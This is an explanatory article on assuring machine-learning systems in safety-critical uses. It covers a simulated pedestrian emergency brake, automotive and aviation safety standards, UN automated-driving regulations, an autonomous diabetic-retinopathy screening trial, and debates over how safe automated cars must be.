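# Assuring machine learning in safety-critical uses: what must be shown before a system leaves its narrow task

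## What does it mean to assure a system that learned its task from data?

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for brakes, flight controls and infusion pumps, whose software consists of instructions that programmers wrote. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Such models now read medical images and drive cars with nobody at the wheel, and manufacturers are introducing them into aircraft. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill. Most are also mission-critical, meaning that a failure defeats the system's purpose.

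An approval covers one use in one setting. A manufacturer that wants to move a system to a wider task, such as driving on more roads or in worse weather, has to justify confidence in it again. As the task widens, it becomes harder to specify fully what the system should do and to make it do so nearly every time. Both difficulties appear even in a very small system. For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator, and published its requirements, training data and test results. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic) uses the camera image to determine whether it is a pedestrian. If the network classifies it as a pedestrian and the image passes some plausibility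 checks, the car brakes at full power.

How much such a system must do depends on where it operates and on what the human still does. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its design covers. SMIRK's ODD covers single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The industry describes how much of the driving the human still does using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

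| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver does all the driving. |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system controls either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest. |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system controls both, and the driver supervises throughout. |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving within its ODD, and a person must take over on request. |
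| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving within its ODD and reaches a safe state, often a stop, without human help. |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, wherever a human could drive. |

A system at Levels 3 to 5 counts as an automated driving system (ADS) because it performs the complete driving task. Borg and colleagues put SMIRK at Level 1. This fits only loosely, because SAE's levels describe systems that drive for a sustained period, and an emergency brake acts for a few seconds. A human driver remains in charge and can brake first, which is what matters for safety.

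### How the network learns

The developers first generated images by running 4,928 simulated scenarios in which one of eight human figures moved across or along a road, and 100 more with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. Software marked the pedestrian's position in each image with a box. The developers kept some of the human figures out of the training data so that they could later test the network on them.

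The network contains about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called weights, whose starting values carry no information about pedestrians. The training program runs eight images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the difference between the network's boxes and the correct ones. For each weight it then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and changes the weight accordingly:

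new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this with the next eight images, and for SMIRK it went through the whole training set ten times. The developers then froze the weights and chose a confidence threshold of 0.448, above which a detection counts as a pedestrian. A lower threshold would catch more pedestrians but produce more false alarms.

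The network's behaviour followed from the combination of images, loss and layout that its developers chose. Nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody could tell by reading the network's 7.5 million weights how it will respond to a man carrying a ladder.

Developers want a trained network to generalise, meaning to give correct outputs on images outside the training set, and they use test images to estimate how well it does. On one test set, SMIRK's network found 134,948 of 135,139 pedestrians, a recall of 99.9%. It found 609 (78%) of the 778 pedestrians who touched the edge of the frame. This group made up 0.6% of the pedestrians in the test but accounted for 88% of the misses.

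Overall recall is an average, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in the test data, and the mix of cases differs from street to street. Suppose that on a narrow street with parked cars a fifth of the pedestrians appear at the edge of the frame. If the network's recall for each kind of case stayed the same, its overall recall there would be 0.8 × 99.98% + 0.2 × 78.3%, or about 95.6%. The share of pedestrians missed would be some thirty times the share missed in the test. Engineers call such a difference between test data and use a distribution shift. The test set also contains no rain, darkness or crowds, so it can't be used to estimate recall in those conditions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that even an accurate estimate of the long-run error rate may not match the errors that occur over a finite stretch of driving.

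### From hazards to lines of code

Conventional safety engineering starts from the possible harm and works down to the software. In the car industry, the governing standard for functional safety, or protection against malfunctions, is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury arising from a malfunction, and safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

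Engineers first list the hazards and rate each one by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved can avert the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into requirements for the vehicle, the hardware and the software. Programmers write code to meet the requirements, and testers check each stage against its own requirements, starting with single units of code and ending with the whole vehicle. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) count 83 software methods in the standard that support this process, from coding rules to types of test.

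The analysis identified two hazards for SMIRK. The first is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, which the developers rated as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes when no pedestrian is there ("ghost braking"), which can also kill and which the driver cannot counteract. These ratings depend largely on the driver. In a Level 4 car nobody would be there to brake, so a miss by the same network would carry a far higher risk.

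The developers derived one safety requirement from the two hazards, that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A short piece of ordinary code implements part of this requirement by calculating the time to collision and comparing it with four seconds. A reviewer can find that comparison in the code, trace it to the requirement and the hazard behind it, and test it at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds.

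Aviation formally requires this tracing. The American and European authorities approve aircraft software mainly under a document called DO-178C, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). It sorts software into levels from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. The underlying principle, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is that developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This reveals both missing functions and functions nobody asked for. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) sets out two steps for checking coverage. Testers confirm that their tests exercise every requirement, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified.

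SMIRK's developers could trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard and to requirements on the data, for instance that the images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, but they could not trace it into the network's weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map weights to particular functions, because an algorithm set them all automatically and people cannot read the result. Testers can still measure code coverage, but full coverage does not show whether the network detects pedestrians at the edge of the frame. A network's code is a simple series of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every image, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

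Training data cannot replace the missing specification, because it contains only examples, while a specification applies to every input of a kind, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, giving more weight to those that the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but people cannot interpret the model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods, such as code inspection, do. Assurance of a neural network therefore depends heavily on testing. The software part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, has a third edition in draft. UL Solutions' *What to expect with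 version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecasts that the new edition will adapt the requirements to machine learning and will not be released before 2027.

Aviation engineers have tried to fit neural networks within the existing rules, which is easier where a failure would do less harm. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the second-lowest level of criticality, because the objectives for low-level requirements, where the tracing fails, apply only from Level C up. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which proposes a sign-reading network for Level C, concedes that directly identifying the requirements that emerge during design is practically infeasible, and it omits code coverage as unrepresentative.

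A deeper reason for the difficulty is the lack of a theory of how learned models operate and fail. Engineers know what to control and test in hardware because it follows physical laws, and in written code because it follows logic. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports the view of an expert seminar that nobody yet has a comparable theory for learned models.

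### Harm without a malfunction

SMIRK's network can miss a person at the edge of the frame even when the processor works, the code is correct and the weights are the ones the developers approved. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of harm, so ISO wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It addresses risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the system's specification or performance. It applies to all levels of driving automation but excludes functions such as airbags, for which ISO considers the existing methods well established.

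SMIRK's own tests produced this kind of harm even when the network performed well. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the system always began to brake at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to brake. Troubitsyna and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, and regard a safety score for a machine-learning component alone as a contradiction in terms.

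ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a car can meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. An upright adult crossing 40 metres ahead in daylight is a known, safe scenario for SMIRK, while a pedestrian half out of the frame is a known, hazardous one. Unknown safe scenarios are those that nobody thought of but that the car would handle well. Nobody can give a current example of an unknown hazardous scenario, because naming one makes it known. Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable.

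Developers use verification to check a system against its requirements, which cover the known hazards. For example, testers can measure what percentage of pedestrians within 80 metres the network detects and compare it with the required 93%. Validation checks whether meeting the requirements gives people what they need in use. Under ISO 21448, this includes searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. Developers add each one they find to the known hazards and may have to change the design. At the end, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario they did not find.

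### Specification and reliability

Under SMIRK's requirements, the network must identify pedestrians in any upright pose. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not cover people who sit or lie on the road. If a pedestrian trips and falls in front of the car, the car could drive on without breaching the pose requirement, and tests based on the requirements would not include this case. This is a specification problem, which means that the stated requirement, the training objective or the data does not capture what people want the system to do.

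The pedestrian at the edge of the frame illustrates a reliability problem, in which the requirement is clear but the system does not meet it often enough. The car should detect this person, and the developers asked for partial views in the data, but the network still missed 22% of them.

Machine learning models have error rates far above the failure rates that safety engineers are used to. For the most critical safety functions in industrial machinery, the target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the error rate of common classification models between one in ten and one in a thousand. The comparison is rough, because the standards apply those targets to random hardware faults and not to software, and an error on one image is not necessarily a failed demand.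 SMIRK processes ten images a second, so a later image can make up for a miss. But when the network was tested, its misses clustered. Within 80 metres it missed 0.17% of pedestrians, counting each image separately. If the misses were independent, about 0.003% of all runs of five images would contain two or more. In the test, 0.21% did, about seventy times as many.

The two problems need different remedies. More training images of people at the edge of the frame, or a better network, should reduce missed detections there. But neither gives any assurance about a person lying on the road until someone adds that case to the requirements and the data.

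A single error limit can involve both a reliability problem and a specification problem. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It passed easily, at 0.28%, but missed more than a fifth of pedestrians at the edge of the frame, which is a reliability problem. The 7% limit also has a specification problem, because it applies to the average although the developers wanted the network to work in every situation within the operational design domain (ODD).

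## Why were narrow systems approved first?

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, so no authority had to approve it. The UN's first rules on approving an automated driving system for real roads, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect in January 2021. They cover automated lane keeping, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes within one motorway lane while the driver does other things, such as using the car's screen. The manufacturer submits a sample car and its design documents. A testing organisation audits the documents and tests the car, and the resulting approval covers every car of that type.

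The original version of the regulation applies only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly means congested traffic. Drivers can switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The car may not leave its lane, and its sensors must reach at least 46 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation does not class as an emergency manoeuvre, a car stops from 60 km/h in about 28 metres. That leaves about 18 metres, or one second of driving, to react to a stationary obstacle.

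### The cut-in rule

The regulation's most exact requirement concerns a car that moves over from the next lane into the space ahead. Engineers measure the danger by the time to collision, which is the gap between the two cars divided by the difference in their speeds. They take it at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if

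time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The other car must also be slower and hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

The formula describes a car that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by the speed difference times 0.35 seconds during the delay, and by the square of the speed difference divided by 2 × 6 m/s² during braking. Dividing the total by the speed difference gives the formula. For a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. The gap is then 11.8 metres, of which the car uses 3.5 during the delay and 8.3 while braking.

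If the other car cuts in only 10 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.0 second and the rule no longer applies. A car that reacted exactly as the formula assumes would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 17 km/h, although one that braked harder might miss it. The drafters accept that a system may not avoid every collision under such conditions, but they forbid it to switch itself off and require it to reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

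A tester can therefore use a second car, a track and measuring equipment to determine whether a car meets the cut-in rule. The threshold was negotiated. In February 2020, four months before the UN adopted the regulation, its working party was still discussing the terms of the formula, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### Handing over and stopping

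The regulation also prescribes what happens when the system reaches its limits, for instance at roadworks or in bad weather. The system must prompt the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and step up the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin to stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt. It must therefore keep driving safely for those ten seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres. It then slows at no more than about 4 m/s², stops with its hazard lights on and stays there until someone drives it away. Engineers call a stable state like this a minimal risk condition.

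This arrangement depends on the driver being able to respond. The system must have detected at least two signs of this, such as eye blinks or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over. It also asks the driver to take over if they unbuckle the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second.

### What changed when the task grew

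In September 2020, before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), now known as the 01 series, allows this speed, covers buses and lorries, and lets cars and light vans change lanes without a command from the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group had agreed to start with passenger cars so that it could finish on time, so not all of the original limits reflected a judgement about safety.

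The cut-in formula stayed the same, but the wider task needed new rules. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The regulation does not include a reason, but an obvious one is the danger of stopping in a lane of fast traffic. From 130 km/h, a car slowing at 4 m/s² needs nine seconds and 163 metres to stop, compared with four seconds and 35 metres from 60 km/h.

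To change lanes, the system must also allow for traffic behind it. In an ordinary lane change, it must not force an approaching car to brake harder than 3 m/s², and it must leave a gap at least as long as the distance it travels in one second. It may assume that the other driver will start braking 0.4 seconds after the system begins to cross the lane marking, if its sensors detected the full width of the approaching car for at least a second before that, while the system was already moving sideways. Otherwise it must allow 1.4 seconds. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume that a car is approaching at the edge of their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Suppose the system is driving at 100 km/h where the limit is 130. The assumed car is then travelling 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, faster than the system. It gains 6.7 metres in the 0.4 seconds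 before it brakes and 46.3 metres while braking, and the required gap adds 27.8 metres. The rear sensors therefore need a range of about 81 metres.

This is still a calculation that a tester can check. Other additions are less exact:

- **Cars two lanes away.** The system must judge whether another car is about to move into the same gap, based on "aspects such as" its indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. The regulation sets no threshold for this judgement.
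- **Pedestrians.** A person may walk onto a motorway even though the law forbids it. The original version required the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crossed at up to 5 km/h, at any speed at which it could operate. The new version keeps this requirement up to 60 km/h. Above that, the system need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".
- **After a collision.** Originally, the car had to stop after any collision it could detect. It must now respond as national traffic rules require, if a competent and careful driver would have noticed the collision.

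The new version also added public-road tests to the track tests. Regulators therefore extended a narrow approval within two years, but in several places they replaced a pass-or-fail rule with a judgement.

### A diagnosis with a known answer

Medicine reached a similar point in 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician looking at the images. The disease damages the retina and is a leading cause of blindness in adults of working age. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The paper lists the developer, IDx, among its authors' affiliations.

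The developer froze the system before the trial began. Ten primary care sites then enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. After four hours of training, existing staff took four images of each patient's retinas. One algorithm checked whether the images were good enough and prompted the operator to try again if they were not. A second checked for lesions typical of the disease and reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. Researchers could therefore compare each of the system's results with an independent grading.

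The investigators had discussed the pass marks with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Complete results were available for 819 people. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

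The system narrowly passed the sensitivity test. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial does not exclude a true value below 85%. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The investigators still considered this enough to rule out the inferior performance they had defined beforehand.

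An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in an earlier laboratory test. The share of cases missed in the trial was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's reference images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also point to less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. The laboratory figure would have been a poor guide to performance in a doctor's office.

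The steps that follow a result limit the consequences of an error. An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, so a false alarm should not lead to unnecessary treatment. Guidelines recommend annual checks for people with no or mild retinopathy, so a later examination may find a missed case. The system can also return no result, as it did for 33 people whose images were too poor, 10 of whom had the disease.

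The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect only retinopathy, and only in adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of the disease. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can indicate glaucoma. The system referred five of them for suspected retinopathy and cleared the other six. Clearing those six people met its requirement as long as they had no retinopathy, although a patient might expect an eye doctor to mention the enlarged cup.

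Since then, autonomous screening has spread to more products and places. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper from 2026, reviews several later studies. A competitor, EyeArt, found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes in England. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, autonomous screening raised the share who completed their eye examination to 100%. *Endocrinology concepts for diabetic retinopathy care* also describes a multicentre trial in which Ipp and colleagues tested the detection of sight-threatening retinopathy. All of these studies concern diabetic retinopathy. The 2026 paper also identifies a drawback of autonomy: when clinicians stop reading the images, the system loses the continual feedback that their corrections provided.

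### Keeping a human in charge

Lane keeping and retinopathy screening are narrow because the system does a small task alone. Manufacturers can also let a system do much more while leaving the driver responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is based on this arrangement. It covers driver control assistance systems at SAE Level 2, which may operate on ordinary roads as well as motorways.

The drafters acknowledge that such systems are not designed for every situation. They write that compliance with traffic rules during a manoeuvre "might not be fully achievable", because the rules are complex and differ between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Regulation 157, by contrast, requires a lane-keeping system to follow the traffic rules of the country it drives in, because nobody is supervising it.

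The wording of Regulation 171 reflects this division of labour. It uses "the system shall" for requirements that must always hold and "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent the system from meeting. It uses "shall be designed to" for behaviour that testers cannot easily check directly, and assessors examine the design instead. An approval can therefore include requirements that would be too uncertain for an unsupervised car.

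Much then depends on how well people supervise. The drafters warn that the better a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will watch it. They require the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, and to warn an inattentive driver and finally stop. But they acknowledge that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is thinking about something else.

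In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that would let assisted-driving systems start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that humans are "notoriously ill-suited" to passive supervision. Its statement refers to extensive research but gives no figures for how much attention drivers lose or how many crashes result. ETSC also says that Europe has no central body to collect reports of such crashes, which makes the effect hard to measure.

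A driver using lane keeping under Regulation 157 normally gets at least ten seconds' warning before the car begins to stop itself. A driver supervising a Level 2 system may get no warning, because the system may not detect its own mistake, so the driver has to notice and correct it immediately. In this respect, the driver has to do more with the less automated system. The soundness of an approval that relies on supervision therefore depends on the evidence that drivers actually supervise.

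### What the approved tasks have in common

Limits of this kind are also common outside cars and clinics. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 specialists judged that most deployed autonomous systems work in bounded environments, with simplified functions or restricted contact with people. They based this opinion on discussion and case studies and did not survey deployed systems. Their examples include a maintenance robot that works inside a fenced solar farm and a mine-inspection drone designed to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. The specialists regard many such limits as sensible engineering choices that make certification possible.

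Lane keeping and retinopathy screening share four properties that made them easier to approve.

| Property | Lane keeping, original rules | Retinopathy screening |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded inputs | One motorway lane, up to 60 km/h | Retinal photographs that pass a quality check |
| A requirement that can be tested | Avoid a cut-in collision above a stated time to collision | Detect more than mild retinopathy |
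| A measurable outcome | The cars collide on the test track or they do not | The result agrees with the reading centre's or it does not |
| A safe way to stop or hand over | Ask the driver to take over, then stop | Give no result, or refer the patient to a specialist |

A few approvals cannot prove that all these properties are necessary. Level 2 systems, for example, have much less tightly bounded inputs and rely far more on handing over to the driver. But all four properties are weaker in a driverless car travelling through a city.

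When an automated car leaves the motorway, its inputs change more than anything else. Nearly every journey now includes pedestrians, cyclists, oncoming cars and crossing traffic, which the motorway rules exclude by limiting where the system can be used. An operator can still restrict the car to certain streets, speeds and weather, but can't control who steps into the road. When some of the workshop participants rated their case studies, they gave fully autonomous cars high scores for every property that might need checking, from safety and security to social and legal norms. Farrell and colleagues attribute this to the relatively open environment and the people in it. A factory robot and a firefighting drone scored much lower overall.

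Some requirements remain testable on city streets. A tester can stage a cut-in there as well as on a motorway, and check whether the car brakes in time. It is much harder to set a threshold for when a car should give way to someone standing at a crossing looking at a phone, or when it may cross a solid line to pass a delivery van.

A car needs less distance to stop at city speeds, but where it stops matters more. If it stops in its lane, it may block a junction, a tram line or an ambulance. If it has no driver, it also can't begin by asking one to take over, as in the motorway procedure. Remote staff may be able to help, but the operator then has to show that the staff can understand the scene and respond in time.

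People can still measure the outcomes of city driving by counting crashes, but most city driving involves no crash and has no single correct answer to compare it with. In the retinopathy trial, 198 patients had the disease, and the reading centre supplied a correct answer for each. Someone would also have to set the equivalent of the 85% pass mark in advance, by deciding which crashes count, over what distance and compared with which drivers.

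## How safe must the system be, and who decides?

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk, or the standard of human performance, that a system must meet before an authority approves it. Criteria differ enough that the same car could meet one and fail another. In aviation, the criterion is a maximum failure rate. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Most proposals for automated driving compare the system with either the average human driver or a competent and careful one.

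### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European guidance for large aircraft limits each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from the accident record of the time. Aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

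Crashes on American roads killed 40,901 people in 2023, or 1.26 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is one death for about every 2.6 million hours of driving, a rate some 380 times the aviation figure.

The two numbers measure different things, however. The aviation limit applies to one type of failure in one aircraft. If all hundred types are added together, the ratio falls from 380 to about four. The road figure also covers deaths from every cause, including drunk driving and pedestrians' mistakes, while the aviation limit leaves out pilot error. Finally, the road figure is a record of actual deaths, whereas the aviation limit is a design target for catastrophic failures, each of which can kill hundreds of people.

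An automated driving system (ADS) makes the comparison even harder because it replaces the driver. A misjudged gap at a junction, which used to count as human error, becomes a system failure. Applying the aviation limit to every such error would hold the car to a standard that aviation does not apply to pilots. Even for aircraft, engineers calculate failure probabilities mainly for hardware. They have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a mistake in software, so they rely on a rigorous development process.

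### Reasonably practicable

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted this phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose an extra sensor costs £300 per car, and fitting it to 100,000 cars would prevent six deaths over the cars' lifetime, at £5 million per death prevented. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million in its appraisals, so the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. To leave it out under the stricter test, the manufacturer would have to argue that a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and it might lose. The sensor could therefore be required even on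 a car that already drives more safely than people do.

The regulator that enforces the Act, the Health and Safety Executive, also suggested limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An activity should not normally expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, whatever its benefits. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. The regulator does not apply these limits to road traffic, but road crashes killed about one American in 8,200 in 2023, which is above the upper limit. In Britain, they killed about one person in 40,000.

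### Which human?

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government proposed that authorities license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a criterion engineers call a positive risk balance. The system must be safer than the average for human drivers, which includes those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

Drunk driving alone raises the average death rate considerably. About 30% of American road deaths in 2023 occurred in crashes that involved a drunk driver. If drunk drivers covered 1% of the distance driven (an assumption for illustration), the death rate for everyone else was about 71% of the average. A car that was 20% safer than the average driver would have a death rate of 80% of the average, 13% higher than that of sober drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober would be at greater risk.

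Comparing the system with a competent and careful driver avoids this problem, but no database contains such a driver's crash rate. Someone has to define how this driver behaves, and the result of the comparison depends on that definition.

### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), and in later papers with the law professor William Widen, that automated cars are not safe enough just because they reduce deaths on average. One reason is that risk can move from one group to another. Pedestrians made up about 18% of American road deaths in 2023. Suppose automated cars reduced total deaths from 1,000 to 900, but pedestrian deaths rose from 180 to 270. Total deaths would fall by 10%, while pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use an automated car, would face 50% more risk.

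A good average safety record can also hide careless driving. Automated cars don't drive drunk and need not speed, so they could cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers even if they habitually drove past stopped school buses. If a human driver passed a stopped school bus and hit a child, a court would not excuse the driver for having an excellent record. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold the computer driver, and through it the manufacturer, to the same duty of care as a human driver in each case.

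The best-known argument for accepting a modest improvement is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They simulated road deaths over several decades under different policies. One policy allowed automated cars onto the roads when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and others only when they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not save a significant number of lives in any scenario they examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

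The harm from delay depends on how much of the driving automated cars would do. Cars that were 10% safer would have prevented about 4,100 American deaths in 2023 if they had done all the driving, but only about 41 if they had done 1% of it. Kalra and Groves's largest estimates of lives saved build up over decades, as automated cars spread and improve. Their argument is therefore stronger against holding the technology back for many years than against a delay of a few months to investigate a particular fault.

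They also take the 10% improvement as given. Americans drive about 79 million miles for each road death, so a new fleet has to cover an enormous distance before anyone can measure a 10% difference. For this reason, Koopman doubts claims about lives saved. Even if the average were certain, it would not settle who should bear the risk. Regulators can require a better average and add other conditions, for example that no group of road users becomes less safe and that the manufacturer corrects dangerous driving behavior even if it has not yet killed anyone.

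Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim both to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall.

### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They apply to SAE Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the forum adopted the same technical core in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Japan, South Korea and EU members. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China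 and Canada, each of which decides whether to turn it into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. UN News had reported that it would take effect in about a month.

An ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The lane-keeping rules turned part of this standard into a formula for cut-ins, but the new rules contain few such formulas. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft GTR as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley found no quantitative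 performance requirements in the draft.

Regulators examine how the manufacturer established that the system is safe. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car is off the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

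The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can cover millions of kilometres overnight, but a simulated camera may never suffer from glare or dirt. Manufacturers therefore have to show that their simulations are credible and state their limits. The authority can demand further tests, and it checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance that SAE International proposed for collisions during testing. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

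After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report safety-relevant events. Each car must also carry a recorder that stores data about the automated driving and protects it against tampering, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission is studying measures of the dangerous driving that precedes them. It tested several on recordings of everyday driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best measure it reported, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashing that warnings based on this measure alone could still be mostly false alarms.

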